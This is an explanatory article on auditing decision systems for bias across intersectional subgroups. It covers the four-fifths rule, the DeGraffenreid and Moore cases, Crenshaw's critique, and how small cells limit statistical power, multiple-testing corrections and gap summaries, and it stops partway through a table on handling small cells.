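# Intersectional Subgroups in Bias Audits: Precision of Conclusions against Statistical Power

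## What a bias audit compares and why attributes are combined

A bias audit checks whether a decision system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. The system may be a written test, a panel of interviewers or a machine-learning model that ranks applicants; the calculations are the same. The auditor picks one or more protected attributes (characteristics such as race, sex or age on which the law or the auditor forbids unjustified differences), sorts the records by those attributes, and computes the same few statistics for every group. Researchers who study AI systems call this disaggregated evaluation. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version as splitting the data by group and measuring the system's performance separately within each.

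A single-attribute group, such as all women, is defined by one protected attribute. An intersectional subgroup, such as Black women over 50, consists of people who share a given combination of values on two or more protected attributes. A cell is an intersectional subgroup as it appears in the audit data, with its count of people. Combining attributes can expose unfairness that an auditor would miss by examining race, sex and age separately, but it also leaves fewer people in each group, which makes conclusions less reliable.

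### Selection rates, error rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer considers 100 men and 50 women for a job, and hires 40 of the men and 30 of the women. These figures come from San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example*. The last three columns below are illustrative additions that assume we know which applicants could have done the job.

| | Applicants | Hired | Able to do the job | Able but rejected | Unable but hired |
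|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 45 | 9 | 4 |
| Women | 50 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is 40% for the men and 60% for the women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the men's is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The false negative rate is the share of able applicants whom the employer turned down. It is 20% in both groups, with 9 of 45 able men and 6 of 30 able women turned down. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, which is 87% for the men and 76% for the women.

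Herlihy and colleagues express these quantities as probabilities computed within a single group. Y = 1 means that a person merits the favourable decision, and Ŷ = 1 means that the person receives it. The selection rate is P(Ŷ = 1), the false negative rate is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1), and accuracy is P(Ŷ = Y). If a system produces a score instead of a yes or no, Ŷ = 1 means that the score reaches a cut-off.

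The measures give different results for this employer. Men have a lower selection rate, the false negative rate is the same for both groups, and the employer judges women less accurately. Which measure matters depends on the harm at issue. Herlihy and colleagues use the example of a hospital model that refers high-risk patients to extra care after discharge. A group with a low selection rate gets less of that care. If a group has a high false negative rate, the model fails to refer many of its patients who will end up back in hospital.

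The choice of measure also depends on what the auditor can find out. Calculating accuracy or the false negative rate requires knowing the truth about each person, and an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that establishing this truth is typically costly, which makes audit data scarce even before it is divided into groups. A selection rate requires only a list of who applied and who got the job, so it is the natural starting point for a hiring audit.

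The best-known yardstick for selection rates is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny:

selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group < 0.8

The rule comes from the employee-selection guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces the federal ban on discrimination at work. A ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", a disadvantage to a group that the employer must then justify. The men's ratio in the table, 0.67, is below four-fifths. Equivalently, the men's 40% is below 48%, which is four-fifths of the women's 60%.

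Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the rule's threshold may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the figures suggest adverse impact but the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC allows evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. The agency now plans to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027, and that the change would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

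### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The case for combining attributes came out of employment law. In 1975 five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1970 the company kept women off most of the assembly line. Some women worked in the cushion room, where the plant made seats, but none of them was Black. Before 1970 the plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor. It then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

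In January 1974, during a recession, the company cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 under a union agreement that the last workers hired would be the first laid off. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, including all the Black women except the janitor.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the plaintiffs wanted to sue on behalf of Black women as a distinct group. Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused in May, holding that the suit could allege "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". He rejected the sex claim, partly because General Motors had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. He thought the race claim belonged with another race case already pending against the company, and dismissed it without deciding its merits. The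 plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim.

On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the result on the seniority system because, under two new Supreme Court opinions, an ordinary seniority system was lawful even if it carried forward discrimination from before the Act. The court sent part of the case back and wrote that it did "not subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning, but it did not revive the idea of a combined claim.

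Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term "intersectionality", used the 1976 ruling as her leading example of the "single-axis framework" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). This framework treats disadvantage as running along one category at a time. The women General Motors had hired before 1964 were white, and the court took their presence as enough to show that the company hired women. Crenshaw pointed out that this approach limits sex discrimination to what white women experience and race discrimination to what Black men experience, so Black women are protected only when their treatment matches that of one of these groups.

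The judge had already replied to this argument. If Black women were a protected class, he saw no obvious limit to the new classes that would follow, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Crenshaw answers that courts already accept combined claims from white men. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination cannot show that the employer mistreats white people in general, since it treats white women well, or men in general, since it treats Black men well. Crenshaw found no court that had rejected such a claim for that reason. She also acknowledges that other courts had held that Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Act, does protect Black women. These points answer the complaint of unfairness to employers fairly well. The judge's remark about permutations is harder to dismiss, because combining attributes does multiply the number of groups, and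 auditors face this problem as soon as they start to divide their data.

Crenshaw argues that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and that adding Black women to an existing framework will not repair that framework. An audit table cannot capture all of this. Adding a row for Black women is a much more modest step, but it is the part of her argument that an auditor can act on with data.

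### How a disparity vanishes from the totals

The same effect is clearest when two racial groups, A and B, are each divided into men and women, with 100 applicants in each of the four cells. The employer selects 70% of the men of race A and 70% of the women of race B, but only 30% of each of the other two groups.

| | Race A | Race B | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Women | 30% | 70% | 50% |
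| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Audits by sex and by race each compare selection rates of 50% and 50%, so every single-attribute impact ratio is 1. But women of race A and men of race B have an impact ratio of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, just over half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. More data would make the 50% estimates more precise but would not reveal this disparity, because the advantages and disadvantages cancel exactly in each total.

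Exact cancellation requires an unusual employer, but a disparity can be diluted in the overall rates simply because the affected subgroup is small. Suppose 900 white men, 900 white women, 300 Black men and 100 Black women apply for jobs, and the employer selects half of each group except Black women, of whom it selects 20. The selection rate is 47% for all women and 50% for all men, an impact ratio of 0.94. It is 42.5% for all Black applicants and 50% for all white applicants, a ratio of 0.85. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for Black women is 0.40. This example is closer than exact cancellation to what happened in St. Louis, where the record of other women stood in for the record of women in general.

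A smaller cell has less effect on the totals that contain it, so those totals can hide more severe treatment of its members. Examining small cells separately can therefore reveal the most, but their figures are also the most affected by chance.

### Chance, confidence and power

The examples so far treated each rate in the data as the system's underlying rate. A real audit covers a limited number of decisions, and another month's applicants would have produced somewhat different rates under the same system. The gap between the rate in the data and the underlying rate is sampling error.

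Chance can move the observed selection rate in a small cell far from the system's true rate. If a system selects half of the people in a group, a cell of ten people will show a selection rate of 30% or less about one time in six, just as ten tosses of a fair coin will give three heads or fewer. Such a result is therefore unremarkable. In a cell of 100 people, a rate that low would occur only about once in 25,000 times, so it would be much stronger evidence that the true rate is below half.

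A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The auditor computes it with a method that, over repeated samples, produces ranges containing the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. That rate is not the probability that one particular interval contains the true value. For three heads in ten tosses, a standard interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and for thirty in a hundred, from about 21% to 40%. The wider interval is consistent with a fair coin and also with one that lands heads less than a tenth of the time.

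An auditor who must give a verdict can make two errors, either raising a false alarm by finding a disparity where none exists or missing a disparity that does exist. Auditors usually limit false alarms first. They call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. In a test of whether a coin is fair, an auditor who tosses it ten times would call it unfair only after 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads, because including 2 and 8 as well would raise the false-alarm rate to 11%.

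Now suppose the coin is unfair and lands heads 30% of the time. The ten-toss test will detect this only about 15% of the time. With a hundred tosses, the auditor can call the coin unfair at 39 heads or fewer, or 61 or more, and will detect the unfairness about 98% of the time. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a disparity of a given size that really exists. Power depends on the size of the disparity as well as the number of tosses. If the coin landed heads 45% of the time, the hundred-toss test would miss the unfairness about six times out of seven.

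When power is low, a finding of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence that a system is fair. After a hundred tosses, it is decent evidence against a bias as large as 30%. After ten, it is almost no evidence, and an auditor who reports it as a pass is reporting a result that mostly reflects the small size of the cell. Himmelreich and colleagues show how much the verdict then depends on the burden of proof. Under what they call the optimist's model, auditors presume that a system performs acceptably for every group until the data show otherwise. Under their pessimist's model, auditors call the system fair only once the data show acceptable performance for every group. With thousands of people per cell, the two models would usually lead to the same verdict. Data from a cell of ten will rarely overturn either presumption, so the verdict largely depends on which one the auditor starts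 with.

Intersectional subgroups of ten people are common. Himmelreich and colleagues note that n two-valued attributes produce 2ⁿ subgroups, and that a plausible European list of six attributes, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, produces 2,592. Even three attributes can leave some subgroups very small in a fairly large dataset. Herlihy and colleagues analysed one set of 5,000 diabetes patients in which 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and six were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Gender, age and race or ethnicity divided the patients into 32 subgroups, of which eight had fewer than ten people and nearly half had fewer than 25. An auditor who tested all 32 at the 5% significance level should also expect one or two false alarms even if the system were perfectly fair.

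Courts faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions at a company where Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts. The courts would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to rely on the figures for Black women alone. The appeals court observed that promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number, and it declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. Crenshaw, who also discusses this case, notes that a plaintiff in this position may not have enough Black women colleagues for a statistically significant result.

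Moore's claim described her situation far better than a claim about women in general would have, but she had far less data to prove it. Auditors face the same trade-off, because each attribute they add to an audit makes the conclusion more specific but less certain.

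## How group size limits what an audit can detect

### How cells multiply and empty

The number of cells in an audit is the number of categories for each attribute, multiplied together. For the European list of Himmelreich and colleagues, that is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12, or 2,592. The list leaves out age. Adding three age bands would raise the total to 7,776, and an audit of 10,000 people would then average about 1.3 people per cell.

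Cell sizes vary much more than an average suggests, because each added attribute keeps only a fraction of the people in a cell, and a rare category keeps very few. In the diabetes data of Herlihy and colleagues, 23% of the women were over 80, and only 1% of those were Hispanic, which left six people. Larger datasets have the same problem. The Adult dataset, an extract of US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods, covers 48,842 people. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found that many of its combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

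Such cells can determine the result of an audit. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy in each of 18 benchmark datasets, and in four of them it had ten people or fewer. In one, it consisted of six Native American men aged 25 to 45. The researchers averaged results across three models, which made 18 predictions about these men in total, and a single wrong prediction was enough to give them the lowest accuracy.

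In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) generated artificial patient records to test an audit procedure for clinical risk models. They drew cohorts of 12,000 patients for each disease and divided them by 15 attributes and three combinations of them, which produced 78 cells. The median cell held 308 test patients, 54 cells held fewer than 500, and the smallest, for uninsured Black patients, held 30.

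Suppose a company has 10,000 applicants, and its auditor groups them by two sexes, five racial categories and three age bands, which makes 30 cells. The largest cell has 1,500 people and the highest selection rate, 60%. The smallest has 40 people, of whom the company selects 20. The smallest cell's impact ratio is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, so it passes the four-fifths rule.

### The margin of error around one cell

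Treat each decision as an independent draw that equals 1 (selected) with probability p and 0 (rejected) with probability 1 − p. The mean of such a draw is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, so the number selected out of n people has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n turns it into a rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the underlying one:

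SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In large samples, about 95% of observed rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the underlying rate. For the cell of 40, the standard error is √(0.25/40), or 0.079, so the 95% interval runs from 34.5% to 65.5%. Even if the auditor treats the largest cell's 60% as exact, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.09. The cell's pass is therefore compatible with both a serious breach of the four-fifths rule and a slight advantage over the largest cell.

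Because the margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many people. The cell would need 160 applicants to bring its margin below 8 points. For all 10,000 applicants together, the margin is about 1 point.

The formula is unreliable for very small cells. Himmelreich and colleagues used it to calculate a lower bound on accuracy for a cell of one person and obtained an impossible −11%. If a company rejects all five members of a cell, the observed selection rate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval has zero width, making the rate appear to be known exactly. *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) recommends bootstrapping for small groups, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed records and measuring how much the result varies. Bootstrapping does not help with the five rejections, because every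 new sample would also consist of rejections. The paper also uses Newcombe's hybrid score method, a formula for the difference between two rates. Its interval does not shrink to zero width in such cases, so it is safer for cells of this size.

### How many people a comparison needs

An audit compares cells, and both rates in a comparison carry sampling error. The two variances add:

SE of the difference = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

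For the company's smallest and largest cells, the standard error of the gap is 0.080. The observed gap of 10 points is 1.25 standard errors, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The cell of 40 contributes about 98% of the variance, so its size limits what the audit can detect, and doubling the large cell would barely reduce the standard error.

The same reasoning gives the number of people an auditor needs. A difference is significant if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For a power of 80%, the true gap must therefore equal at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With n people in each of two groups, solving for n gives

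n = 2.80² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An auditor needs about 385 people in each group to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, but about 6,700 in each group, some 17 times as many, to detect a difference between 5% and 4%. Both pairs get the same result under the four-fifths rule because each has an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The larger requirement matters for hiring, where employers often accept only a few applicants in a hundred. If the company's 10,000 applicants were spread evenly over 30 cells, each cell would have 333 people, too few to detect even the difference between 50% and 40%.

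An auditor who cannot choose the group size can instead solve the equation for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true disparity that the test would detect with the stated power. The table gives approximate values for two equal-sized groups, one with a true selection rate of 50%.

| People in each group | 95% margin around a 50% rate | Smallest drop from 50% detected with 80% power | Impact ratio at that drop |
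|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±19.6 points | 35 points | 0.31 |
| 40 | ±15.5 points | 29 points | 0.43 |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 19 points | 0.62 |
| 385 | ±5.0 points | 10 points | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 6 points | 0.88 |

The test on the company's cell of 40 can detect a slightly smaller disparity than the table suggests because the comparison group is so large. Its minimum detectable effect is about 22 points, or a true selection rate of 38% against 60%. If the true rate were 48%, at the four-fifths threshold, the test would detect the disparity only about a third of the time. In still smaller cells, even the most extreme outcome may not reach significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for each cell size.

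*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors publish the minimum detectable effect, or an equivalent power analysis, alongside the raw disparities, confidence intervals and cell counts. It also recommends that they report cells without a significant result as unresolved. This seems right, because "no significant difference" is much more informative when readers also know, for example, that the audit could only have detected a gap of 22 points or more.

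### Error rates use only part of each cell

Selection rates are easier to estimate than error rates because they use everyone in the cell. A false negative rate covers only the people who merit the favourable decision, and a false positive rate covers only those who do not. If 12 of the company's 40 applicants could do the job, the n in the formula for the false negative rate is 12, and a rate of 20% has a margin of about 23 percentage points either way. If none of the 40 could do the job, the false negative rate is undefined.

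*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses a dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers. Sex, education, marital status and age divided the 15,000 customers in the training half into about 285 subgroups, with an average of 12 defaulters each. In the test half, the authors could compare true positive rates, meaning the share of actual defaulters whom the model identified, for only about 246 of 286 subgroups.

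A simulation shows how quickly power grows with the number of actual positives in a group. The simulated model had a true positive rate of 85% for a very large group and 70% for several small ones. When a small group had five actual positives, a significance test detected the 15-point gap in 9% of cases. With 30 positives it did so in 52% of cases, and with 120 in 95%. The true gap was the same at every size, so an auditor who saw only the result for five positives might well have called the model fair.

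Choi and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, with no disparity to find. They simulated a classifier that made mistakes on 10% of people in every group, and compared a group of 10 with the other 990 people in the data. Over 100 runs, the middle 90% of the differences in false positive rate ranged from −0.115 to 0.188. The range was wide because 30% of the people in their example were actual positives, so only seven members of the small group could be false positives. Each false positive moved the group's rate by 14 percentage points. With none, the classifier looked biased in the group's favour, and with two it looked badly biased against the group.

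The same effect can reverse an audit's ranking of its findings. In Roy and colleagues' artificial patient data, the largest difference in error rates between racial groups averaged 27 points, and the difference between patients with and without secure access to food averaged 19 points. Yet the food-security gap was significant for all 16 diseases and the racial gap for only 11. The smallest racial group contained about nine patients with the disease in question, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. An auditor who ranked attributes by significance would have put food security first because of these patient counts.

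### Testing many cells at once

Testing all 30 cells at the 5% level, instead of just one, makes a false alarm likely. If the system treats every cell equally and the tests are independent, each test has a 95% chance of raising no false alarm, and the chance of no false alarms across all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The auditor therefore has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 tests, a cell counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large) is below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each test, which is 30 × 0.05/30, or 5%. This limit also holds when groups overlap, although the correction is then stricter than necessary. Himmelreich and colleagues present the correction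 for independent groups and say that overlapping ones need more care.

The Bonferroni correction reduces power because it raises the required gap from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors. With two groups of 385 people, the chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40% falls from 80% to about 37%, and restoring it to 80% would take about 780 people per group. For the company's cell of 40, the minimum detectable effect grows from 22 points to about 30. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), an audit of AI hiring tools, warns that Bonferroni can be too conservative, especially when samples are small.

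Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict target. Their method limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised, which they call the false discovery rate. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroup audits in three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the highest rank k at which the p-value is no larger than (k/m) × 0.05.
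3. Flag the cells at ranks 1 to k.

Suppose the company's audit produces the five p-values below, and the other 25 are all above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0036 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0046 | 0.0017 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 0.0062 | 0.0017 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 0.0310 | 0.0017 | 0.0083 |

The auditor would flag all five cells without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, and only the first with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the second cell, even though it misses the threshold for its rank, because the fourth cell meets its own. Benjamini and Hochberg give a medical example with 15 comparisons between two treatments for heart attacks. Three differences were significant with Bonferroni, and their method added a fourth, a reduction in deaths.

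Benjamini and Hochberg note that their method gains more power when more of the tested differences are real. If the company mistreats many cells, their small p-values together loosen the threshold each one has to meet. If it mistreats only one, that cell usually has to meet the strictest threshold, which is the same as Bonferroni's. So the method helps least when a system harms a single intersectional subgroup and treats everyone else alike, which is when an intersectional audit is most needed.

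The original proof of the guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, extend it to groups that do not overlap, such as the company's 30 cells. They also extend it to groups that overlap in any way, as long as the outcome is binary, which would let the auditor test all women alongside Black women. But their result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as the data grow without limit, so it gives little assurance about a cell of six people. The same is true of a similar result that Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) prove in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, which requires every group's share of the population to stay above some fixed minimum.

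How strictly to correct depends on the audit's purpose. Tang and colleagues distinguish certifying a violation, where a false accusation does serious harm, from screening for problems, where missing one is worse. They also test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerated limit rather than whether it differs from zero. For certification, they keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% in large samples, but they accept a higher rate for screening. At their simulation settings, one of their screening tests would flag a group exactly at the tolerated limit about 13% of the time. An auditor can defend either choice if the report states which one applies.

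No correction removes the underlying loss of power, and an extra attribute adds to it in two ways, by shrinking the cells and increasing the number of tests. Suppose that each of 30 cells holds 385 people, and that the auditor wants to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 40% with a Bonferroni correction. The power is 37%. If another two-valued attribute splits every cell evenly, there are 60 cells of about 192 people, and the power drops to 9%.

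### Why the largest gap overstates unfairness

Many audits skip statistical testing and report a single summary, such as the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest. This kind of summary tends to exaggerate the disparity between cells, because chance is likely to have raised the highest observed rate and lowered the lowest.

Suppose an audit covers ten cells of 25 people, all with a true selection rate of 50%, so the true ratio between any two cells is 1. On average, the highest observed rate will be about 65%, the lowest about 35%, and the ratio between them about 0.53. Even though the system is even-handed, it would pass the four-fifths rule across all ten cells in fewer than one audit in 300.

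The effect shrinks slowly as cells grow. If the company selected half of every cell's applicants on average and its 10,000 applicants were spread evenly over the 30 cells, the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest would still average about 0.80. That is the four-fifths threshold, so a fair system would fail roughly half of its audits.

Lum and colleagues examined six summaries of this kind, including the difference and the ratio between the extremes, the average distance from the mean, and the variance between groups. They proved mathematically that some are biased upward, and they found the bias in all six in simulations. They divided about 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and the bias grew with the number of groups. This can mislead an auditor who compares attributes. With 40 languages and 15 age bands, a model will tend to look more unfair by language than by age even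 if its true performance varies equally across both. For the same reason, an audit of intersectional subgroups will tend to report a larger gap than an audit of single attributes, even if the system treats people at the intersections no worse.

The KAISEN data may contain an example. The three combinations of attributes showed the largest error-rate gaps in the benchmark, between 58 and 70 points. They also had the most cells, from 8 to 14 each, and their smallest cells averaged nine or fewer patients with the disease. Roy and colleagues did not test these gaps for significance and do not claim them as findings. Some of the excess may well be real, since the researchers built disparities into the data, but the raw gaps cannot show how much.

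Lum and colleagues propose a correction for one of the six summaries, the variance between groups, because its bias has an exact formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The auditor estimates the squared standard error of each cell, subtracts the average of these values from the observed variance, and sets any negative result to zero. In the example with ten cells of 25, the squared standard error is 0.25/25, or 0.01, and the observed variance will also average 0.01, so the correction rightly removes essentially all of it.

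A bootstrap confidence interval for the corrected variance needs a second correction, because bootstrapping adds its own sampling error to the error already in the data. Each resampled rate therefore has nearly twice the sampling variance. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both parts. Lum and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated groups that averaged 50 people. When the groups had identical true performance, the 95% intervals from the uncorrected and singly corrected variance never contained the true value in 1,000 runs, while the double-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When true performance ranged from 10% to 90% across groups of equal size, the uncorrected, singly corrected and double-corrected intervals contained the true value in 15%, 68% and 95% of runs, respectively.

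They then trained a model on the Adult data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity in true positive rates by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. The apparent certainty of the first result therefore came from ignoring sampling error. The second result does not show that the model is fair, because some of the groups were tiny, such as the oldest age band, which made up 0.1% of the test data.

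The corrected variance is a better overall measure than the largest gap, but most auditors want to know more than how much cells differ in general. It does not identify the cell that does worst, and it can make a severe but isolated disparity look minor. If one of 30 cells has a true selection rate 20 points below all the others, the standard deviation between cells (the square root of the variance) is less than 4 points. Finding that cell still requires a usable estimate for each cell, which methods such as the structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues are designed to provide.

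## Choosing the attributes, the categories and how finely to divide them

The company with 10,000 applicants had 30 cells because of the attributes and categories its auditor chose. Another auditor could add disability, use ten racial categories or draw the age bands elsewhere, and might reach a different conclusion about the same applicants. An auditor can use statistics to work out how much each choice reduces precision, but the choice depends on which harms the auditor has reason to look for.

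### Which attributes and categories to include

The judge in the General Motors case feared that combined claims would multiply without limit. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, replies that endless subdivision is a serious problem only in the abstract, because a real audit's purpose, along with the law, history and setting, narrows the list of subgroups. Crenshaw needed only two races and two sexes for her argument. Wang gives the example of a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra, where gender, race, age and learning ability plausibly matter but sexual orientation and marital status probably do not. Wang would examine combinations of these attributes only where the auditor has a specific hypothesis about them.

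The categories within an attribute need the same care. US law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, but Wang points out that a popular discrimination test for AI language models compares people over 60 with everyone younger. This test puts people in their fifties in the comparison group, so a model that mistreated them could even look biased in favour of people over 60.

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, measured how much such choices affect the ranking of models. Nine papers had used the same data on a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, with seven different combinations of data version, protected attribute and category boundaries. They trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them. The performance rankings were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the fairness rankings had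 an average correlation of only 0.04. Some of this disagreement is expected, since a model can be fair by age and unfair by marital status. Even so, a bank that wanted the fairest model would have picked a different one depending on which combination it used.

Some people fit none of the usual categories. According to Wang, sorting Americans into Black and white leaves out 11%, and sorting them into men and women leaves out 1–2%. An auditor might reasonably count a multiracial person in two racial groups, but counting a nonbinary person as both a man and a woman would contradict what the person has reported. The available data also limit which attributes an auditor can choose. Of the 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues examined, none recorded religion and only three recorded disability.

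How finely to divide the people who do fit is a separate problem. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) found that the best categories for building a model may differ from the best ones for judging it. They trained models on Californian census data that labelled Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, as two, or as more than ten (Hmong, Cambodian, Asian Indian and so on). For every model, they measured the largest gap in true positive rates among the finest groups. The finest training labels did not always produce the smallest gap. For predicting long commutes, an algorithm that used two broad groups produced the smallest gap, 3 percentage points.

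The researchers found this only because they evaluated every model on the fine categories. They recommend that auditors generally do the same, with error bars for small groups and the larger group's result alongside. Their own experiment left out any group with fewer than 300 people, or with fewer than 30 people in either outcome class. For a yes-or-no classifier, 30 actual positives give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points around a true positive rate of 80%, so estimates can be fairly rough even for groups that meet these minimums.

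### Kong's objection to ever finer cells

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that dividing data into ever finer cells misreads intersectionality. In Kong's view, racism and sexism together harm Black women, and an auditor who focuses on combinations of labels overlooks both. Kong's example is commercial face-analysis software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on anyone else. The standard image collections contained mostly white people and men. Kong suggests that the poorly paid workers who gathered the images may have treated white men as typical humans, and that companies that employed few Black women were unlikely to notice. An auditor who asked only for equal error rates would leave these conditions unchanged.

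Kong also argues that auditors who work with combinations have no good point at which to stop adding attributes. Thirty binary attributes produce more than a billion subgroups. Using fewer means choosing among them, and Kong regards the usual grounds for choosing as arbitrary. The law was slow to recognise gay people, for example, so auditors who include only legally protected groups will miss others that it has yet to recognise. Limiting the audit to groups with enough data will miss people whom discrimination has kept out of the data.

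The best reply is that a cell comparison can be evidence of harm without explaining it. Kong's own argument starts from such a comparison, in which the software misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Without those figures, there would have been much less reason to ask who collected the images. McCall's *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005) describes research in which scholars "provisionally adopt existing analytical categories" to document inequality between groups. An auditor can use census categories in this way without believing they explain anything.

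US pay data show how the two kinds of work fit together. In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, Gasdaglis and Madva reproduce figures for 2013 in which white women earned 78% as much as white men, while Black women earned about 85% as much as Black men. The cells show that the gap between the sexes was wider among white workers, but they cannot show why. To explain it, Gasdaglis and Madva cite research on households, which found that white married mothers in comparatively well-off families work outside the home less than other married women do.

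Gasdaglis and Madva also address the problem of where to stop, by treating intersectionality as a guiding principle for inquiry. On their view, every set of categories stays open to revision, and whether a further division is worthwhile depends on the evidence. An auditor who stops at race, sex and age therefore needs a reason, which someone with evidence about disability can challenge. Giving reasons keeps the choice from being arbitrary, though Kong is right that it will always be open to dispute.

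The reply fails where the categories are part of the harm. Kong quotes Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary writer, on airport body scanners that require the operator to press a button for male or female. Whichever button the operator presses, the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious. Records from such a scanner have no nonbinary category, so the false alarm rates for men and women could be equal even if nonbinary travellers set off the alarm almost every time. Dividing those records more finely would not reveal the problem, so the auditor would have to collect new labels or interview travellers.

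Kong also denies that equal rates amount to fairness. If a philosophy department admits ten of 30 white men and one of three Black women, the rates are equal, but Kong thinks it might be fairer to admit two or all three of the women, given the obstacles they face in the field. This dispute is mainly about what should follow from an audit. Three applicants would also be too few for an audit to distinguish a policy of admitting a third from one of admitting two-thirds.

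### Keeping, dropping and merging small cells

After the auditor chooses the attributes and categories, some cells will still be too small for a precise estimate. Each of the five common ways to handle these cells lets the auditor answer a different question.

| Choice | Question the auditor can still answer |
|---|---|
| Keep every cell | Does any cell show a disparity large enough to stand out from chance? |
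| Drop small cells | Do the larger groups fare alike? |
| Merge small cells into "other" | Do people outside the larger groups fare differently on average? |
| Merge along a hierarchy | Does a broader group, such as Black women of all ages, fare differently? |
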